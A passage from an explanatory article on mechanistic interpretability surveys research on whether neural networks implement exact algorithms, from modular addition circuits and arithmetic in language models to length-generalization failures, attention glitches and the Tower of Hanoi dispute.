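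This network therefore passes the Galilean test that the two-pair network failed. When researchers remove the parts of its computation that don't belong to the rotation algorithm, the network gets better at the task, so most of the mismatch is noise around one algorithm. That algorithm is exact, though it isn't the textbook one. The account is not quite complete, because single-frequency formulas fit only 433 of the 512 hidden units well. Replacing those 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

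Earlier in training, the same network fits the critics' description better. It memorizes the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes through the data. The rotation develops over the next 8,000 passes, but the network still gets most new pairs wrong. It starts to get them right only as the memorized answers fade. If researchers keep only the five frequencies, the loss starts to fall well before the complete network improves on new pairs. For thousands of passes, then, the errors come from memorization interfering with a rotation that already partly works.

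### A procedure with a blind spot

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design can lead a network to learn a different procedure. On addition modulo 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. The standard network added angles, a method they called the Clock. The other network also placed the numbers on circles but averaged the two points, a method they called the Pizza.

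For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07). It lies at 15°, half the angle of the right answer. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the center, so the line determines the answer. However, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center itself. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, although 3 + 9 comes to 12 o'clock and 2 + 8 to 10 o'clock. The score of each possible answer *c* reflects this problem:

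score = |cos(half the angle between the inputs)| × cos(angle of the sum − angle of *c*)

The first factor shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs that come closest, so a little noise can hide the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues exposed this weakness by reducing the networks to a single circle. The Pizza network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two inputs, which did not happen with the Clock network. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network 100%. Neither complete network made errors, since inputs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

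Textbook addition does not explain these failures, since it makes 3 + 9 no harder than 3 + 8. The rotation of angles does not explain them either. The averaging method explains both why the network succeeds and which sums it gets wrong when damaged, as the critics would predict. But averaging is also an algorithm. In exact arithmetic with an odd modulus, its first factor is always positive and the right answer always scores highest. The critics are therefore right about the textbook method here, but a defender of idealization can treat the averaging method as the ideal algorithm instead.

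Even then, part of the match is approximate, because the network has to double the angle of the midpoint and ReLU units can't do this exactly. In a simplified version of the method, the ReLU units compute |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| instead of cos 2*t*, with an error of up to 0.17. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this step in real networks.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many other networks, most of which fit neither description neatly. Among one-layer networks with perfect test accuracy, only 34% met their strict criterion for arranging the numbers in clean circles. Among networks with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later detailed analysis.

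### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that all these networks share one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split one large modular sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 60 and 41 modulo 91, we can work with 7 and 13, the factors of 91. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 4 and 6, which add up to 3 modulo 7. Divided by 13, they leave 8 and 2, which add up to 10. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

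This can't work exactly for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks instead use groups of nearly equivalent numbers. With a modulus of 66, a unit with a frequency of 11 completes one full turn every six numbers, so it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and 18. With a modulus of 67, a similar unit's responses to those numbers fall slightly, from 1 to 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96. Such a unit narrows the answer to an approximate group, and units with other frequencies narrow it further until one number stands out.

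Their evidence covers feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers. Units in the first layer very closely matched single waves, and in many settings the researchers could replace the units with formulas and keep perfect accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. According to their theorem, for a modulus of 113, six random frequencies are enough to give a 95% chance that the right answer leads every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 also tended to use frequencies that give exact groups, which suggests that the link to the theorem is more than a loose analogy.

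Whether this makes the Clock and the Pizza the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare them to a search procedure written with different data structures. At that level, the networks use one algorithm and differ only in how they carry it out. This shared description may be enough to explain their correct answers, but it doesn't predict that a damaged Pizza network will fail on nearly opposite inputs while a damaged Clock network won't. Explaining the errors therefore requires a more detailed description of how each network carries out the algorithm.

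The shared algorithm is also quite permissive, requiring only that some frequencies be chosen at random and that units pick out approximate groups containing the answer. The researchers don't know why a network with a trainable input layer or more depth learns a few frequencies while a simpler one learns all of them, and they wonder whether everyone has missed something in what the networks learn. By contrast, *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes the algorithm for modular addition as fully reverse-engineered.

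An orderly mechanism had looked disorderly in networks trained on modular multiplication. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that these networks used all frequencies equally, and they did not try to write down a complete algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which is mainly about multiplication, attributes this result to the choice of coordinates. When the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding those logarithms.

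Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. So 4 is the fourth power of 3 and 5 is the fifth. To multiply 4 by 5, we add these exponents to get 9, subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps, and look up the third power, which is 6. This is correct because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. A researcher who looked only for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers would have mistaken part of this algorithm for noise. Researchers should therefore check whether a different translation of the numbers reveals a pattern before they call the unexplained part noise.

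### Rules of thumb in language models

The networks above were trained almost entirely on one small task. A language model learns arithmetic as a byproduct of predicting text, so there is less reason to expect it to learn one clean procedure.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, and reported mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each problem applied one of the four basic operations to two numbers, both small enough for the model to read as a single token, or unit of text.

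In their running example, 226 − 68 = 158, one hidden unit is active when the answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another type of unit responds when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for a narrower range could rule out the last two.

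Swapping activations between problems, one component at a time, identified components that account for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer on problems that the model gets right. About 200 hidden units in each of the 16 later layers are enough for high performance. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these units to at least one rule that a person could state. It counted a match when the problems that activate the unit and the problems the rule covers overlapped by more than 60%.

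They then switched off all the units for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it did on other problems. In a further test, switching off units from several of the rules that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units from unrelated rules.

The account explains the model's own errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues hypothesized that either too few rules apply to the problems the model gets wrong, or the rules that do apply support the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had more applicable units on average. Total support for the right answer was only slightly lower for the wrong ones, but they took this as the main cause of failure. This partly explains the errors, but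 it can't be used to predict which sums will fail without first measuring the units.

They also tracked Pythia-6.9B through training. The rules developed gradually, starting from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and they found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method. The small modular network, by contrast, memorized first and generalized later.

### Circles in language models

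A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that nearly the same models do have an algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

On their account, a model represents a number by its position on four circles and a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the position on the line gives the number's overall size. The researchers call this shape a helix, and a position on it has nine coordinates, two for each circle and one for the line. To add, the model combines the positions of the two inputs into the position of their sum, as the modular network does.

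For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 puts 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum lands at 95. Neighboring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so it shows the rough size of the answer more reliably than its last digit. Both circles put 95 and 195 at the same point, so only the line distinguishes them.

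To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the state that the helix formula gives for a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the new right answer by up to 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase from the real internal state. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

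In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the end of the problem, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. With only 1% of its hidden units working normally and the others held at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs of those units with values from wave formulas preserved about three quarters of that performance.

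Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that creates the sum's helix. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the modular network, but the Pizza algorithm shows that circular representations alone don't establish this. The sum's helix has less influence in Llama 3.1, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. In three of five other numerical tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the same size, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

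*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model describes carrying the one. The Anthropic researchers tested mechanisms of this kind by suppressing or replacing internal features and checking the effect on the output. Their method traces one problem at a time, so it doesn't measure what share of all sums the mechanism explains, and we can't compare it with the figures above.

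### Do the circles and the rules conflict?

These accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. A unit that is active when the sum ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, and it also responds to one part of the circle that repeats every 10. A unit for answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to the line or to the circle that repeats every 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

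If switching off the units for one rule causes selective errors, that is good evidence that the units matter. It is only weak evidence against an algorithm, because a network that adds angles would fail in the same way. McCracken and colleagues found that each unit in the modular networks responds only to certain groups of answers. Removing the units that respond to answers ending in 5 would therefore harm sums ending in 5 the most, even in a network that adds angles.

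Wrong answers could be more informative. The table gives the errors we would expect from each method when a model adds two-digit numbers.

| Method | Likely wrong answers to 36 + 59 | Sums most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition with a dropped carry | 85 | Only sums with a carry |
| Rotation with noise on the circle for last digits | 94 or 96 | All sums about equally |
| Last digit plus a poor estimate of size | 85 or 105 | Sums with the worst estimates, with or without a carry |
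| Many partial rules | Any number that enough of the rules support | Sums where the rules support the right answer weakly |

An answer of 85 could come from column addition with a dropped carry or from a poor estimate of the sum's size. To tell which, we would need to test a sum without a carry, such as 32 + 53. A dropped carry can't affect that sum, but a poor estimate could still turn the correct answer, 85, into 75 or 95.

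All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse when the numbers were larger. Column addition with dropped carries doesn't predict this very well, because the ones digits of 83 + 95 are no more likely to produce a carry than those of 23 + 15. Rotation with the same noise everywhere doesn't predict it either, since every position on a circle is equally easy to rotate. Both accounts need an extra assumption, for example that the models represent large numbers less accurately because those numbers appear less often in text. The partial rules can accommodate the pattern, but a long enough list of rules, like a patched algorithm, can accommodate almost any other pattern too.

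Nikankin and colleagues searched for the responsible components using only problems that the model gets right, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only such problems in their patching experiments. This reduces noise, but the 96% and the 86% are therefore shares of only successful behavior. GPT-J gets about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and a high score on the other 8,050 doesn't show that the same mechanism produces the errors.

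Column addition doesn't describe any of these models well. None of the three studies found it, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a carry variable which seemed to control the tens digit in Llama 3.1 was probably a false match. For GPT-J and Pythia, a set of partial rules arranged around circles seems the best description. The circles explain why the rules combine so well, but a model that gets a fifth of all two-digit sums wrong is not carrying out an exact procedure with a little noise. Llama 3.1 is accurate enough for an exact algorithm to be plausible, but the evidence for rotation is weakest in that model. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use two partial rules that together give the right answer whenever the estimate of the sum's size is close enough.

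These conclusions may not apply to current models. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the newest models in these studies came out in 2024. The later studies support the 2024 finding that individual units respond to simple patterns in the numbers, but they used models of the same generation and differ in how they interpret those patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the work on modular arithmetic and on addition in toy models among the field's early studies, and mentions recent calls for claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable and reproducible.

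How a model tokenizes numbers may matter as much as its age. Llama 3.1 receives 36 as a single token, so it can place the whole number on a circle at once. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, receives 3 and 6 as separate tokens and must somehow combine them, as the other models must for numbers too long for one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that human methods of addition depend on separating numbers into digits, so a model that receives one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition.

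## What failure on unfamiliar inputs shows

Researchers can rarely analyze a network as thoroughly as they have the small ones trained on modular addition. An easier test is to give the network inputs unlike its training examples, such as longer numbers. If it fails, people often conclude that it had learned to imitate the algorithm without ever implementing it.

This inference combines two claims. The first is that a network that gets some ten-digit sums wrong doesn't implement column addition exactly for ten-digit numbers, which is true by definition. The second is that it wasn't doing column addition on three-digit numbers either, even though all its answers there were right. This doesn't follow, as the example of the test network showed. Geiger and colleagues avoid this mistake. If the child in their example failed with arrows, they would conclude that the child represents, at best, sameness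 "within some limited domain".

### Five explanations for one failure

If a network adds numbers of up to three digits perfectly but fails on longer ones, the failure could have at least five causes, and each requires a different experiment to test.

| Explanation | How the long sum goes wrong | Intervention that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Another procedure that agreed on the training distribution | The network works out each digit from its own column and the three to the right, so it gives 0 for 9,999 + 1 | Change the carry out of the ones column in a short sum. If the higher digits don't respond as column addition requires, the procedure was already different there |
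| Inputs encoded so that the procedure is not engaged | The network has no experience with the code that marks a tenth digit | Replace the internal state for the unfamiliar code with the state for a familiar one. The answer should become right |
| Limited memory or precision | The network has no room for all the digits | Add room or precision and leave the procedure alone. Errors should begin at a greater length |
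| A competing mechanism | The digits resemble a well-known number, and another part of the network completes it | Switch off that part. The right answer should reappear |
| Small errors that accumulate | Each carry is slightly imprecise, and the imprecision grows from column to column | Reset the state to its exact value partway through. Errors should begin later |

Only if the network uses another procedure is it true that it never did column addition.

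For the test network, the intervention is the earlier repair, which caps each difference at 1 and makes every answer on whole numbers correct. So the first step keeps all the information the circuit needs, and the errors come from how the later layers respond to the size of the differences. The same repair does not help the method that compares the first number with the third and the second with the fourth. On (5, 5, 6, 7), both of its differences become 1, and it still wrongly answers "same". Both systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, but only the test network has the circuit's first step.

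### A counter that drifts

In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained recurrent networks to accept strings like aaabbb, a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. The obvious algorithm counts up for each a and down for each b, and accepts if the count ends at zero. They compared two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Each network had ten hidden dimensions and trained on strings with up to 100 a's.

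The LSTM was right for up to 256 a's. Beyond that, it rejected strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and accepted strings with one extra b. An LSTM can use a memory cell as a counter. At each step it multiplies the old value by a learned quantity, called a gate, and adds a new value multiplied by another gate. To count exactly, both gates have to be 1, but their formula only approaches 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. After 50 a's and 50 b's, it would be half a count too high. If the network tolerates an error of at most half a count, a mismatch of about 0.002 per pair would be enough to make it fail after 256 pairs. The drift also explains why the network accepted strings with one extra b, since the extra b cancels a surplus of one count. The counter was still clearly visible in the network's activations on a string of 1,000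 a's and 1,000 b's, which the network got wrong.

The GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1, so it can count higher only by making finer and finer distinctions between those values. It accepted strings with one b too many once they had 39 or more a's, which is well inside its training range, and its activations showed no clear counter. On 1,000 test strings with up to about 200 a's, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

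The LSTM's failure beyond 256 is weak evidence against the counting algorithm, because a network that counts with a slight mismatch would also fail there. Rounding the counter to the nearest whole number after every symbol would test this explanation directly. If drift is the only cause, the rounded network should keep working far beyond 256.

More precise arithmetic would not help here, because the mismatch is in the weights. Precision becomes the limit much later. In the usual 32-bit format, a counter that goes up by exactly 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number. A 64-bit format would raise that limit without any change to the weights. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves more generally that, with finite precision, GRUs and recurrent ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which, like all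 physical computers, can't count forever.

### Shortcuts through a long sequence

Sometimes the failure suggests that the network uses a different procedure. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to track the state of 19 simple machines through 100 inputs. One machine holds one bit and flips it whenever the input is 1. The step-by-step algorithm makes 100 updates in a row, but the transformers had at most 16 layers, too few for one update per layer.

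The researchers proved that exact shortcuts exist. A network can work out the combined effect of each pair of inputs, then of each group of four, and so on, which covers 100 inputs in seven rounds. For the flipping bit, it can also count all the ones at once and check whether the total is even.

For all 19 machines, the best of 20 training runs produced a network that was more than 99% accurate. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, so they can't have memorized the answers. But accuracy on the flipping bit fell when ones became more or less common than in training, and it depended on how many ones the sequence contained. If ones and zeros are equally likely, fewer than one sequence in a million has 75 or more ones. Training therefore includes almost no examples of such totals, which matters for a network that adds up the ones and then looks up whether the total is even,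 but not for one that stores only the current bit.

An intervention could confirm this. Raising the network's internal total by two never changes the right answer, so we can keep raising it by two until it leaves the familiar range. If the network then starts to fail, its answer depends on a total and not on a stored bit.

Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the position codes at random during training, so that the network was trained on all of them, improved accuracy but didn't fully restore it. Unfamiliar codes therefore caused part of the failure, and something else, plausibly the unfamiliar totals, caused the rest. When the researchers trained transformers to output the state after every input and to favor recent text, accuracy stayed perfect in these tests.

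The shortcut networks did not carry out the step-by-step algorithm, and their failures were a good clue to this. However, a network that used the seven-round method exactly would never fail, even though it would not carry out the step-by-step algorithm either.

### Rare errors in a one-bit memory

A simpler task gives a network fewer alternative procedures to learn. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained transformers to remember one bit. Each sequence has 256 instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a bit. After "read", the network must repeat the bit that followed the most recent "write".

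In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers then tested the networks on sequences with 98% and with 10%. Any of these sequences could have come up in training, but some would have been very rare. Late in a training sequence, the last "write" is more than 100 instructions back for only about one in 38,000 reads. With 98% "ignore", it is that far back for more than a third of reads.

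The transformers could look perfect on new sequences of the kind they were trained on, but they made scattered errors on the other two kinds. A one-layer LSTM with a twentieth of the training made no errors in any of 100 runs. Among the 10,625 transformers trained, no change to the design or training settings reliably removed every error. Adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data worked best by far, but even then only 6 of 25 runs showed no errors.

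One cause is that a transformer's attention can spread over too many positions. If the right position gets 1,000 times as much weight as any other, it receives 91% of the total among 100 competitors but only 9% among 10,000. Training the networks to concentrate their attention cut errors about tenfold, but some of them then concentrated on the wrong "write", such as one near the start of the sequence. Forcing all the attention onto the highest-scoring position would separate the two problems, because it would remove the errors caused by spreading and leave those where the wrong position scores highest.

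Attention that drifts toward early positions may be a competing mechanism, but language models provide clearer evidence of one. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so something that favors likely text must have affected the answers. GPT-4 is an old model, but the experiment's design is still useful because it keeps the algorithm's steps the same and changes only what the competing mechanism responds to.

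A network may also fail where another with the same architecture and training data succeeds. In the one-bit task, error rates varied significantly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review similar findings that, near the point where an ability emerges, random variation produces clusters of networks that generalize in different ways and have different internal mechanisms. Evidence that one network has no general procedure is therefore weak evidence about its architecture.

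### Can training reach exactness?

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that we should expect failures like these. Ordinary training aims for low average error on the training distribution, and the paper's main point is that achieving this doesn't imply exact learning, which means being right on every input. The paper derives lower bounds on the number of examples a statistical learner needs before it makes real progress toward exactness, and these bounds cover transformers trained with the usual gradient methods.

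When we add two random ten-digit numbers, the chance of a carry running from the ones column through every other column is about one in 2.2 billion. A hundred million random sums would probably not include a single case. Without one, the examples would not distinguish column addition from a method that drops carries that long, so a network could learn the general rule only if its design or training happened to favor it.

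*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with all short inputs. For some tasks, including copying a string with no repeated symbols, this learner provably also handles longer inputs correctly. Parity, the flipping-bit task, is not one of these tasks, which is consistent with the experiments on shortcuts.

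Training can also extend a network's range gradually. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Nayoung Lee and colleagues had transformers solve problems slightly longer than those they had trained on, then trained them further on their own answers. Networks that started with ten-digit addition reached 100 digits. Failure at eleven or twenty digits therefore isn't necessarily due to a fixed limit of the architecture. The result doesn't show that the original network already had the general procedure, because each round of training changed the weights.

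Testing can't show that a network is exact, however it was trained. If a network makes no errors in 300,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below about one in 100,000. The test network makes one error in a million on whole numbers up to 200, so it would usually get through that many trials without an error. To rule out errors like these, we have to look inside the network.

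### When the description breaks down first

Studying a network's internals usually means simplifying them, and the simplified version may fail on inputs that the network handles correctly. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens.

Researchers trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. In the trained networks, the first layer seemed to compute how deeply each position was nested, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the right bracket. The networks predicted closing brackets perfectly on new strings with familiar nesting patterns, almost perfectly on unfamiliar patterns, and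 with about 75% accuracy on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and compared each simplified network with the original. One kept only the few directions in which the internal states varied most, another replaced each state with the nearest of a set of typical states, and the third gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

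With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but often differed on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. A version with eight directions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The directions the researchers kept captured coarse facts, such as whether a depth was odd or even, which were often enough for the familiar strings but not for the new ones. Using typical states caused the same kind of problem.

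Giving all the attention to one position instead made the model slightly more accurate on the test with deeper nesting and left its accuracy on the other tests unchanged. It improved mainly in cases where the original model gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much across other positions. This intervention, suggested above for the one-bit task, shows here that spreading attention caused some of the failures at greater depth.

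The pattern was similar in somewhat larger networks trained to complete Java code, whose simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages. The gap was largest for steps that resemble an algorithm, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. In one network, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for other languages. However, deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

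The test network can reproduce both effects. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the two hidden units for a pair have only three states: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can simplify the network by replacing every hidden state with the nearest of these, which changes nothing on zeros and ones. For the input (1000, 0, 1, 0), the state (1000, 0) becomes (1, 0), so the simplified network gives the right answer where the original fails. For the input (0.3, 0, 0, 0), the state (0.3, 0) becomes (0, 0), so the simplified network wrongly answers "same" where the original is right.

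Someone who had studied only the simplified version would predict that the network fails on (0.3, 0, 0, 0). The network succeeds, so the error is in the simplified version. An algorithm that researchers attribute to a trained network can be wrong in the same way. If the network's behavior differs from the algorithm's on new inputs, the network may have stopped following the algorithm, or the algorithm may have been a poor summary from the start. One way to tell is to refit the description with the new inputs included. If a single description then covers both sets of inputs, the old one had left something out. Friedman and colleagues expect refitting to help in some cases, but they note that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation in a network's states.

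### Predicting errors from internal variables

Descriptions of the algorithm inside a network don't always break down on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that finding such an algorithm helps predict how the network generalizes. They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used algorithms that earlier research had located in networks.

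In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The algorithm compares the price with each amount and answers "yes" if the price is above the lower one and below the upper one. When the researchers changed the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. They wanted to predict which answers would be wrong without checking them.

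The paper's best method takes the internal state that should hold the result of a comparison and copies it from the new question into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, it has probably computed the comparison properly, so its answer to the new question is probably right. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the changed currency, this method scored 0.856, while the model's own confidence scored 0.631. When the names in the two-name task described earlier were in a different language, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767. The method did best in eight of ten such tests.

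This is evidence that a model can have a procedure and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The model still computes the comparison for some unfamiliar questions but not for others, and it answers wrongly more often when it doesn't. A stronger test would be to insert the correct result of the comparison into the runs where the model didn't compute it. If the model then gave the right final answer, the later steps must have been intact and the unfamiliar currency was the only obstacle.

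The method needs an algorithm that someone has already found, and it had little or no advantage on general-knowledge questions, where nobody knows much about the mechanism. In an instruction-following task with longer prompts, the model's confidence predicted errors better than the method did (0.931 against 0.860). Huang and colleagues also found that some internal states passed the usual swap tests almost perfectly but predicted errors poorly. They think the model computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right.

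### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The most public argument of this kind was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player can also use a third peg. A short algorithm solves the puzzle for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. This takes 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

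In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models trained to reason before they answer fail on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles become hard enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but failed with ten, often making its first mistake around move 100. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

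Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the model Claude Opus listed as his co-author. He objected that long solutions exceed the models' output limits and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution. He also reported a small test in which models did well with 15 disks when asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained errors.

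The objection about the unsolvable puzzles was correct. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested models only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, and the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travelers. Output limits could explain only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens for ten disks and 80,000 for thirteen. The limit in Apple's tests was about 64,000, so it could account for failures from thirteen disks up but not at ten. The researchers also had models solve the puzzle in stages, and the models still had difficulty at around eight disks.

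A model that writes a correct program has stated the algorithm, which rules out ignorance of the algorithm as the reason for the collapse. But the computer that runs the program carries out the steps, so the program doesn't show that the model can execute 32,767 moves itself.

Accumulating errors could explain these failures only if models become less reliable as the task gets longer. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves at any length solves five disks 97% of the time and should solve ten disks 36% of the time, not fail almost always. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found such a decline in reliability in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, and it fell further when the preceding text contained the model's own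 mistakes. Models that reasoned before each answer were much less affected by earlier mistakes.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a strategy and the current position, but not the full history of moves. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong.

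Choosing each move by vote is a version of von Neumann's method for getting reliable results from unreliable parts. If the model gets one move in 500 wrong, its chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting is about one in 10⁸⁶⁹. If the errors are independent and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong move wins about eight times in a billion, and the chance of getting all million moves right is about 99%.

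The experiment combines two of the interventions in the table by resetting the state at every step and removing the need to keep a long history in view. Its success shows that a model can be reliable enough at single steps for a million-step solution, even if it would fail if it wrote out all the moves at once. The experiment can't establish why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at ten disks, because it used a different model and supplied the strategy. These results are all from 2025 and don't show that the models of 2026 fail at the same point. An ordinary program kept track of the disks and counted the votes, so if anything implemented the algorithm for all million moves, it was the network and the program together.
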